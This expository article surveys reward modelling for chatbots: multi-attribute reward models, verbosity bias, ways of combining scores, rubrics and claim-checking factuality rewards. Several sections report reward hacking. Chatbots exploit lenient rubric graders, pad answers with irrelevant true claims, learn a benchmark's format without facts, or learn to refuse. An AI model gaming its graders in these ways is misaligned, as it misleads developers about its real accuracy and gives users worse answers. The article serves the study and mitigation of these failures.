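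In either case, a correctness score trained on these ratings will be close to a helpfulness score. The two share 89% of their variation, so estimating a separate weight for each takes about nine times as much data as it would if they were uncorrelated.

Wang, Dong and colleagues trained reward models to predict the ratings directly, with a separate output for each of the five properties. One advantage over training on comparisons is that a rating of 4 is meant to represent the same quality on every question, whereas Bradley-Terry scores have no common zero point. The researchers also argue that a model trained to predict verbosity can learn to distinguish it from quality. But this training doesn't prevent the correctness output from relying on length when longer answers have higher correctness ratings.

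The quality of the ratings seems to matter more than the number of outputs. The team trained the same 70-billion-parameter base model on several datasets. With five outputs, it ranked 66.1% of RewardBench pairs correctly when trained on the original HelpSteer ratings and 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2. It got 73.9% when trained on HH-RLHF, which doesn't have separate ratings, so separate ratings were no advantage when they were poor.

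### Nineteen scores and a gate

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model called ArmoRM that scores 19 properties and then combines the scores. They preferred ratings to comparisons because converting ratings into comparisons loses information. For example, a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 receives the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

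They began with an eight-billion-parameter reward model that four of them had earlier helped to train on comparisons. Keeping its parameters fixed, they fitted a linear layer to its final activations $f(x, y)$ to predict ratings from eight datasets:

$$\min_{W}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert W^\top f(x, y) - s \big\rVert^2$$

where $s$ is the list of ratings and each column of $W$ produces one attribute score.

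Most of the 19 scores turned out to be highly correlated with verbosity, so adding them up would have rewarded long answers. The team therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each,

$$s_i' = s_i - \lambda_i\, s_{\text{verbosity}}$$

and chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the adjusted score had no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of ratings by language models.

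A small network, the *gate*, then reads only the question and returns a weight $g_i(x)$ for each property. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. A request that might lead to an unsafe answer can give more weight to safety, and a mathematics problem can give more to helpfulness. The final score is

$$R(x, y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\, s_i'(x, y)$$

Turning several scores into one is called *scalarisation*. The team trained the gate on ten comparison datasets with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

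ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the original reward model that supplied its activations and 89.3 for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 model, which is more than 40 times as large. It improved most over the original model on reasoning and difficult chat questions. However, ArmoRM also learned from ratings and comparisons that the original model had not seen. The team did not report results without the gate or the verbosity adjustment either, so we can't tell how much the separate scores contributed. They also did not use ArmoRM to train a chatbot.

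Accuracy and length can still become mixed again. The activations come from a model trained on comparisons, and the linear layer can use only what they represent. If correctness and length share a direction in those activations, both scores will depend on it. The verbosity adjustment is also exact only on UltraFeedback. Suppose a standardised correctness score has a correlation of 0.5 with verbosity on UltraFeedback but 0.2 on a developer's own questions. Subtracting half the verbosity score leaves a correlation of −0.29 on those questions, so long answers lose points they may deserve.

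The gate brings back the original problem most directly, because it learns from people's choices. If annotators chose attractive answers to factual questions even when the facts were wrong, the gate will fit those choices better by giving correctness less weight on such questions. A developer can see this shift in the gate's weights and can replace them with fixed ones.

*reward-lens* (2026) compares ArmoRM's internals with those of a Skywork reward model that has a single output. The researchers calculated a provisional score at every layer and recorded the point in the network where the gap between two answers' scores reached half its final size. In the Skywork model, this point came about 90% of the way through, whichever property distinguished the answers. In ArmoRM, it came earlier and varied much more, and on average it came earliest when the answers differed in correctness. The researchers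 attribute the difference between the models to ArmoRM's multiple outputs, but the two models also had different training data.

Typical score gaps were 4 to 10 points for the Skywork model and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM, so a developer who replaces one model with the other must adjust the KL penalty to match the new scale.

### Finding properties without ratings

Ratings are expensive and cover only the properties someone thought of, so researchers have looked for ways to extract properties from ordinary comparisons. A standard statistical tool for this is principal component analysis. The developer takes the difference $d$ between a model's activations for the two answers in each comparison and calculates the matrix

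$$C = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} d_j d_j^\top$$

The eigenvectors of $C$ are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the answers differ along them, and each can serve as a separate score.

These directions may not match properties that people would name. Suppose the answers differ only in accuracy and length, both with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.3. The leading component is then accuracy plus length, weighted equally, with a variance of 1.3, and the other is accuracy minus length, with a variance of 0.7. The leading component would have the same equal weights at any positive correlation. If length varied twice as much as accuracy, the leading component would be almost entirely length. A weighted sum of the components can still recover accuracy, as in the first example, where adding the two gives a multiple of it, but the developer needs examples of known accuracy to find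 the right weights.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, take another approach. Their score is a sum over 1,024 factors,

$$r(x, y) = \sum_k \theta_k(x, y)\, \Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k \ge 0,\; \Phi_k \ge 0$$

where $\theta_k$ is how active factor $k$ is in an answer and $\Phi_k$ is its weight for all answers. The method is Bayesian in that it treats activities and weights as uncertain quantities, with prior distributions that favour small values. Training tries to predict the recorded choices while staying close to those priors, so that a few factors explain each answer and factors with no consistent value lose their weight. The team hope that this will remove spurious features without anyone having to name them.

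They tested a two-billion-parameter version on RM-Bench. On pairs in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, the correlation between score and length was 0.12, down from 0.49 for an ordinary reward model. But the new model ranked only about 36% of these pairs correctly, up from 33.6%, so it still usually scored the wrong answer higher. When the correct answer had the more elaborate style, the share ranked correctly rose from 76.4% to 82.9%. The gap in accuracy between the two kinds of pair grew by about 4 points, even though scores were less correlated with length.

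A possible reason is that the correlation pools answers to different questions. The new model did much better on safety questions (86.5%, up from 75.1%), which accounted for nearly all of its overall gain of 3.1 points. If it learned to give short refusals high scores, the pooled correlation would fall even if the model still gave padded answers higher scores on other questions.

GPT-5 described the factors after reading the answers in which they were most active. Duan and colleagues group them into seven families, none of which is factual accuracy: repeating the prompt, shallow answers, step-by-step or list-like guidance, safety refusals, concise mathematical answers, meaningless output, and compliance with harmful requests. According to GPT-5, one of the highly weighted factors responds to numbered steps and subheadings more than to correctness. Another was most active when a chatbot refused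 to explain how to blow up a balloon. That refusal gains about 0.03 points from the factor. Because weights can't be negative, such a model can never subtract points for padding or a needless refusal. A better answer can score higher only by gaining more from other factors.

The team report that the same seven families appear with different random seeds, base models and datasets, but in their own list, three of the seven are missing from at least one of the five runs. In the run with a different base model, one factor represents shallow answers, step-by-step guidance and harmful compliance, so the factors are less separate than their labels suggest.

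Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, give the chatbot the properties as instructions. GPT-4o infers which properties probably decided each recorded choice, from five groups: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. A classifier then assigns properties to new questions so that each occurs as often as in the original data. If conciseness had decided 20% of the choices, 20% of new questions would come with an instruction to be concise. The team found less drift towards long answers during training, although the method did not target length. But GPT-4o's inferences about people's choices may be wrong, and factual accuracy is not one of the five groups.

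### Combining the scores

Suppose a developer has three separate scores for the two *Frankenstein* answers, each from 0 to 4, and tries two sets of weights. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Correctness | Layout | Verbosity | Weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A: Mary Shelley, 20 words | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Answer B: Percy Shelley, 520 words | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

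The wrong answer, B, wins under the first set of weights and loses under the second. With separate scores, the developer can see why and change the weights without collecting new data. But if answer B gets a 4 for correctness despite its error, it equals or beats answer A on every property, and no weights that reward these properties can put answer A ahead.

The weights also need a justification. Wang, Dong and colleagues combined their scores as

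$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

with nothing for complexity or verbosity, because this separated the preferred answers in RewardBench from the rejected ones best. Weights chosen this way inherit whatever the benchmark rewards. And since helpfulness and correctness are nearly the same score in this data, the formula behaves much like a weight of 1.45 on one property.

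There are also answers that a weighted sum can never choose. Suppose three answers score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) for accuracy and style. With a weight of $w$ on accuracy and $1 - w$ on style, where $w$ lies between 0 and 1, they receive

$$w, \qquad 1 - w, \qquad 0.45$$

Either $w$ or $1 - w$ is at least 0.5, so one of the extreme answers always scores higher than the balanced answer. A chatbot that gave each extreme answer half the time would average 0.5 on both properties and look better than one that always gave the balanced answer, although no user would receive an answer that was both partly accurate and readable.

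| Rule | Answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.7 on accuracy | (1, 0) |
| Weighted sum, 0.3 on accuracy | (0, 1) |
| At least 0.4 on both, then the highest sum | (0.45, 0.45) |
| Highest accuracy, with style only as a tie-breaker | (1, 0) |

The limitation comes from adding the two scores. Multiplying them also produces a single number, but gives 0, 0 and 0.20, so the balanced answer wins. Whether it should win depends on the task. A half-right answer to "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" is useless, but an essay with a few errors may be more useful than an accurate list of facts that nobody can follow.

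A minimum accuracy score prevents good style from making up for a serious error, but noise in the scores can let failing answers through. Suppose the developer requires a score of 0.9, an answer should score 0.85, and the scores have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The answer then passes 31% of the time. If a chatbot produces 16 such answers and their errors are independent, at least one passes 99.7% of the time, and best-of-N selection will choose from those that do. A strict cut-off also provides no training signal on questions where every answer fails, so developers may need to grade the failing answers too.

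A developer who cares most about truth might compare answers on accuracy first and use style only to break ties. Scores with many decimal places almost never tie, so even a meaningless difference of 0.001 in accuracy would decide a comparison, and style would rarely matter. The developer could instead treat accuracy scores within 0.1 of each other as tied, but the resulting preferences can be inconsistent. Suppose three answers have accuracy scores of 0.80, 0.88 and 0.96, and the less accurate ones have better style. The first beats the second on style and the second beats the third on style, but the third beats the first on accuracy. No single score can represent this cycle. Rounding accuracy to fixed levels avoids it, although two almost equally accurate answers can then round to different levels.

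Wang, Dong and colleagues also tried a method called SteerLM, which specifies a target level for every property. They trained a chatbot to write answers with requested ratings, then asked for 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 on complexity and verbosity. The ideal policy for a list of target ratings $a$ is

$$\pi(y \mid x, a) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, y)$$

where $P(a \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the answer has those ratings. An answer that almost certainly lacks full marks for correctness becomes very unlikely, whatever its layout. The target for verbosity can also be a middle level, whereas a weighted sum always treats more verbosity as better or always as worse.

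### Whether separate scores make chatbots more accurate

NVIDIA's team used their 70-billion-parameter reward model to train chatbots in several ways. The next table shows the chatbots' results on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and the average length of their answers to a different set of questions.

| Training | What guided it | TruthfulQA | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 60.3% | 1,514 |
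| DPO | Annotators' helpfulness ratings | 63.2% | 1,532 |
| DPO, then iterative DPO | The same ratings, then the weighted sum | 63.3% | 1,492 |
| PPO | The weighted sum | 56.3% | 1,497 |
| SteerLM, improved version | Target ratings | 59.1% | 1,472 |

Answers stayed within 3% of their original length, which is encouraging for a score that gives verbosity no weight, though the PPO run lasted only 64 steps. Nearly all of the improvement in accuracy came from DPO on helpfulness alone, and the weighted sum then added only 0.1 points. With PPO, a weighted sum that gave correctness the largest weight lowered accuracy by 4 points. The team suspect that PPO drifted because few of its training questions were multiple-choice. The training method evidently mattered more than how the team combined the scores. They did not train a chatbot on an ordinary single-score reward model for comparison.

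Duan and colleagues compared their factor model with other rewards by training two eight-billion-parameter chatbots with PPO and testing them on eight benchmarks. With the factor model, the first chatbot's average rose by 7.5 points and the second's by 0.2, based on the individual scores. They report gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points, but their averages for the starting models don't match those scores. Four of the five competing rewards gave the second chatbot a higher average. Most of the first chatbot's gain came from TriviaQA, where it went from 32.6% to 72.0%. Training on 20,000 general requests is unlikely to have taught it so many facts, but it may have taught it to answer in a form that the benchmark accepts.

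ODIN, the reward model with a separate output for length, is a closer comparison. Its chatbot did slightly better on TruthfulQA than one trained on an ordinary score, but ODIN separates only length, so accuracy and style stay mixed. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trained a chatbot on mixtures of ArmoRM's scores but also used ArmoRM's scores to judge it, so the results would not show any factual errors that ArmoRM misses.

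None of these studies trains two otherwise identical chatbots, one on separate accuracy and style scores and the other on a single score learned from the same ratings. In one common case we can predict the result. If the activations are fixed and linear layers predict the ratings by least squares, as in ArmoRM, the weights for property $i$ are

$$\hat w_i = (F^\top F)^{-1} F^\top s_i$$

where $F$ contains the activations for all the training answers and $s_i$ their ratings. Adding these up with fixed weights $c_i$ gives

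$$\sum_i c_i \hat w_i = (F^\top F)^{-1} F^\top \Big(\sum_i c_i s_i\Big)$$

which is exactly what one output would learn from the combined rating. When every answer has all the ratings, separate scores added with fixed weights therefore produce the same chatbot as a single score. They can do better only if the developer uses them differently, for example by changing the weights with the question or setting a minimum for accuracy, or if learning several properties at once improves the activations themselves. A fair experiment would test these changes one at a time, with an accuracy score whose labels come from people who have looked up the facts.

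## Rewarding accuracy with checks and rubrics instead of preferences

An accuracy score learned from ratings repeats the raters' mistakes, even when other qualities are scored separately. Developers can avoid this by checking accuracy another way, such as with a program, a list of criteria or a search for evidence, and using the preference score only for style. This works well when a question has one known answer. For longer answers, another language model usually does the checking, and padding or confident wording can mislead it too.

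### Checking an answer against a known result

A program can check answers to many factual questions, just as it can check mathematics and code. The method in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives 1 point for a short answer that exactly matches the reference, 0.1 for declining to answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 if the program can't extract an answer. If the program extracts only the author's name, answer A (Mary Shelley, 20 words) earns 1 point and answer B (Percy Shelley, 520 words with headings) earns 0, regardless of their length or headings.

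The reward for declining determines how much the chatbot guesses. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and declining 0.1, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so the chatbot gains by guessing whenever $p$ exceeds 10%. A method called KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. Ignoring its other reward terms, a guess earns $3p - 1$ on average, which beats declining only if $p$ exceeds two thirds. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce KnowRL and four other methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* When they used the learning rate in KnowRL's released code, or skipped an initial round of fine-tuning, the chatbot learned to refuse.

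Matching rules can also misjudge answers. If the reference answer is "Mary Shelley", exact matching rejects "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley". FAITH, another of the five methods, accepts any answer that the reference contains, so "Shelley" passes even though it could also mean Percy Shelley. Amatya and colleagues found that this rule and FAITH's short training examples led the chatbot to give more one-word answers. Its biographies contained 0.4 supported claims on average, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model.

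### Adding a preference score to the check

Hybrid rewards, like the one behind the Qwen3 models, use a check where one exists and a preference score elsewhere. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, trained a three-billion-parameter chatbot on 21,192 questions about images. A program could check the answers to about three quarters of the questions, and a seven-billion-parameter reward model scored the rest. The next table shows the average over three mathematics tests, calculated from the published scores.

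| Reward | Mathematics |
|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 39.3% |
| Reward model for every question | 42.3% |
| Check where possible, reward model elsewhere | 44.4% |
| The same, plus a reward for following the format | 45.1% |
| The same, plus a penalty on short wrong answers | 45.5% |

Replacing the reward model with a check on verifiable questions added 2 points. (The team's main comparison shows a larger gain, but its figures match those for the hybrid with the format reward.) Scores on two broader tests changed by less than a point. The check didn't control length, though, and answers became steadily shorter during training, which often made them less complete. The team therefore penalized wrong answers that were shorter than the shortest correct answer to the same question.

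This hybrid divides questions by type, but the preference score for an open question still combines accuracy and style. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar division for an image-and-text model, with extra penalties to limit exploitation of the reward.

A developer who also wants to reward style on checkable questions has to combine the correctness check with the preference score, and simply adding them can fail. The first imaginary reward model scored the correct answer A at 3.1 and the incorrect answer B at 3.6. Adding 1 point for correctness puts A ahead, 4.1 to 3.6. But that model adds half a point per hundred words, so B would tie with A at 620 words and outscore it if it were longer. Limiting the preference score to a range of less than 1 point would prevent this.

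*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) reports that naive combinations performed poorly in mathematics. Its own combination scored 56.5 on hard-to-verify problems, compared with 54.0 and 54.5 for training on the verdicts of two language models. On such problems, a reward model's score rose quickly before accuracy collapsed.

### Writing a rubric for each question

Most requests have no single result to match, but someone who knows the subject can list what a good answer must contain. A *rubric* is such a list of yes-or-no criteria for one question, each with a weight. A language model acts as grader and decides which criteria an answer meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward as

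$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight. They give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and the avoidance of a known pitfall 0.9.

The next table applies these weights to the *Frankenstein* question, assuming answer B gives the correct date and describes how the novel came about.

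| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | Weight | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names Mary Shelley as the author | Yes | No | 1.0 | 1 |
| Credits nobody else with the novel | Yes | No | 0.9 | 1 |
| Gives the year of publication | No | Yes | 0.3 | 1 |
| Explains how the novel came about | No | Yes | 0.3 | 1 |
| Has headings | No | Yes | 0.3 | 1 |
| **Score of A** | | | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| **Score of B** | | | 0.32 | 0.60 |

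With equal weights, the wrong answer, B, wins because three criteria reward extra material and only two concern the author. With sensible weights, the right answer, A, wins only while the list is short. If the developer adds four more optional criteria that only B meets, B wins by 2.1 points to 1.9, because the optional criteria together reward length, though each looks harmless. The rubric then has nine criteria, within the range of 7 to 20 that Gunjal's team used.

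Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics from reference answers, then used them to train Qwen2.5-7B, a chatbot with seven billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained it on 3,500 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with physicians' rubrics, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Grader's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
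| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Showing the grader a reference answer added 7.8 points without any rubric, and a rubric written from the reference added another 4.2, so access to the right answer accounts for much of the improvement. HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, which favours chatbots trained on rubrics. Multiple-choice science questions avoid that problem, and the relative gain on them over plain ratings was up to 7%. The team did not compare rubrics with an ordinary preference reward model.

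Having the grader read the rubric but return a single overall rating worked best, somewhat better than the weighted sum. With a single rating, however, the developer can't see which criteria produced the score, and the grader can give accuracy and completeness any relative weight.

### Meeting the criteria without being right

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether chatbots exploit their graders. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini (which Gunjal's team also used), or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models then graded the same answers by the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the team measured the share, by weight, of the training grader's newly accepted criteria that all three frontier models rejected.

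| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

When the chatbot was trained with the weak grader, most of its apparent improvement late in training came from credit the grader gave wrongly. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the chatbot trained with the stronger grader kept improving. The weak grader wrongly gave credit about seven times as many times as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds of errors in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, when they inferred a statement the answer didn't make, or when the answer included something merely related to the requirement.

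Such errors would matter in the *Frankenstein* rubric. Suppose answer B mentions that Percy's wife Mary encouraged him, and a lenient grader accepts this as naming her as the author. B's total would then rise from 0.9 to 1.9 points, matching A's.

A stronger grader does not fix a poor rubric. Even when the chatbot was trained with a stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred its answers, while judges without the rubric preferred the original chatbot's. The gains were mainly in completeness, and the judges without a rubric found the trained chatbot less factual, concise and relevant. None of the criteria had a negative weight, so a false statement that no criterion covered did not lower the score. The judges were language models, and the evidence linking these criteria to longer, lower-rated answers is correlational. Still, this is the clearest evidence that a rubric, like a preference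 score, can reward additions at the expense of accuracy.

Several methods from 2026 try to limit this exploitation. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in rubrics before training. It also describes how *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at every training step, so that the chatbot never trains on the same rubric twice. The measurements used in *Rubric Dropout* would be useful with any rubric. Every 20 steps, a stronger grader from another model family marks answers to unfamiliar questions, and the researchers count the criteria that only the training grader considers met. *MetaRubric* (2026) instead revises the criteria during training in response to the chatbot's errors. But a stronger grader won't correct a factual error in the rubric. If the rubric's author believes that Percy wrote the novel, the grader will apply that mistake more reliably.

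### Reward models that reason before judging

A generative reward model, as Wu calls it, writes an analysis of two answers before choosing one. The model can use this analysis to work out the correct answer before layout or length influences its choice. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of analysis. A *broad* analysis judges the answers by many criteria, such as clarity and tone. A *deep* analysis solves the problem first, then judges the answers against that solution.

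The team trained versions of an eight-billion-parameter model first on 9,000 written analyses, then with reinforcement learning on 21,000 comparisons. They sorted the pairs in five benchmarks by whether they test subjective preference or objective correctness. The table shows the share of pairs ranked correctly.

| Type of analysis | Preference, before reinforcement learning | Correctness, before | Preference, after | Correctness, after |
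|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 68.2% | 72.2% | 68.9% | 76.4% |
| Broad | 69.3% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| Deep | 65.9% | 72.8% | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Broad for preference, deep for correctness | 70.0% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 78.7% |

Before reinforcement learning, considering more criteria (the broad version) helped with preference and hurt correctness, while solving the problem first (the deep version) did the reverse. In one published example, a longer answer to a chemistry question examined every option but chose the wrong reaction. The unstructured and broad analyses rated it higher for its thoroughness, and the deep analysis identified the error. But after reinforcement learning, the deep version did as well on preference as the broad one. The evidence for using a different kind of reasoning on each type of task is therefore the last row's smaller gains of 1.6 and 1.0 points.

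The mixed version averaged 79.4% across the five benchmarks, compared with 76.5% for Skywork-Reward-8B, a conventional reward model that gives one score. Its largest lead, 82.7% to 72.4%, was on RM-Bench, the benchmark with elaborate wrong answers, but the conventional model scored higher on both versions of RewardBench. The two also differ in base model and training data, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Reasoning also takes computing time, since the model wrote about 730 tokens for an average judgement.

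A reasoning reward model still learns from preferences. Zhang and colleagues rewarded theirs only for agreeing with the recorded labels. If annotators had chosen answer B, training would have reinforced whatever reasoning led to B. A model that has learned incorrectly that Percy wrote *Frankenstein* will solve the problem wrongly, then mark answer A down for disagreeing with its solution. Some graders also have biases of their own, such as the bias toward flattery that the earlier controlled pairs revealed in commercial chatbots. A developer should therefore give every kind of grader the same four-answer test as an ordinary reward model.

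### Checking the claims in a long answer

For a biography or a historical explanation, a developer may have neither a reference nor a rubric. A factuality reward splits the answer into separate claims, searches for evidence on each and counts how many the evidence supports. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, reward an answer with

$$R = \frac{F}{T + 1} + \lambda \log(1 + F) + \mu\, q$$

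where $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ the number supported. The first term is close to *precision*, the supported share of claims, and the second rewards detail. In the third, $q$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one by the starting model and 0 otherwise, which is meant to keep answers relevant. The team trained an eight-billion-parameter chatbot on several versions of this reward. The table averages the results over six benchmarks, with GPT-4o judging the comparisons against the starting model.

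| Reward | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | – |
| Precision | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

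The reward for precision and detail produced the highest factual scores but the worst answers. The chatbot learned to add true general statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version said he was an immigration attorney, then gave facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term reversed the fall in win rate, but that term is itself a preference judgement by a language model.

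This reward can give the wrong answer about *Frankenstein* a higher score than the right one. Suppose answer B makes 25 claims and only the author's name is wrong. The first term gives it 24/26, or 0.92. Answer A makes a single true claim and gets 1/2, and the relevance bonus of 0.1 is too small to make up the difference. Even a correct answer with 25 true claims would score only 0.04 higher than B, because the name counts the same as any other fact. Chen and colleagues designed the reward for long answers, so this is a reason not to use it on short questions.

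Other formulas have different weaknesses. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) subtracts a fixed penalty for every claim, which discourages guesses but still rewards irrelevant true claims. With a penalty of half a point, answer A would score 0.5 and answer B 11.5. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a binary reward as one of its baselines. If one false claim fails the whole answer, B scores zero, but this rule favours short answers. An answer with 25 claims, each independently 98% likely to be true, would pass only about 60% of the time.

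Amatya and colleagues also retrained Chen's method and compared all five methods from the same starting model. None improved factuality substantially. With about a tenth of the original training, Chen's reward raised precision by 1 to 3 points, while the number of supported claims fell. The shorter training may explain the weak result, and the team trained each method only once. They found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies from the chatbot trained with Chen's reward. The other methods that produced long answers had similar or higher rates, so Chen's reward didn't prevent this filler but didn't clearly cause it either.

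A chatbot can lose points for true facts that the automatic checker's search doesn't confirm. Two of the researchers examined 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the checker was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Using only the subject's Wikipedia article as evidence lowered measured precision by about 20 points for chatbots that gave long answers.

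Checking also takes a lot of time and computing power. Chen's original checker took about two minutes per answer. The team cut this to under five seconds, but used 32 high-end processors for the checking alone. They cite an estimate of $4 per answer for human checking. The checker in *EAVer* (2026) runs fewer searches because it looks up only the claims it rates below high confidence, along with others on the same subject. If it gave a high confidence rating to the claim that Percy wrote the novel, it could approve answer B's central error without a search.

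### Which questions suit which method

| Kind of question | What should decide accuracy |
|---|---|
| A calculation, a program with good tests, or a fact with a known answer | An automatic check |
| An explanation or advice for which an expert can list the essential points | A rubric written from a reliable answer, with heavy weights on errors |
| A long factual answer without a reference | Claim checking, with a separate test of relevance |
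| Two worked solutions without a reference | A reasoning reward model that solves the problem first |

Developers can combine checks and rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which using checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

Preference scores still suit humour, tone, fiction and other requests where the goal is an answer people like. Developers can also use them to choose between answers that have passed the same accuracy check. The method in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a factual checklist, a length penalty and a preference reward model for readability. But a preference model used for readability can still reward a confident mistake. A developer could limit it to style by training it only on pairs of equally accurate answers.
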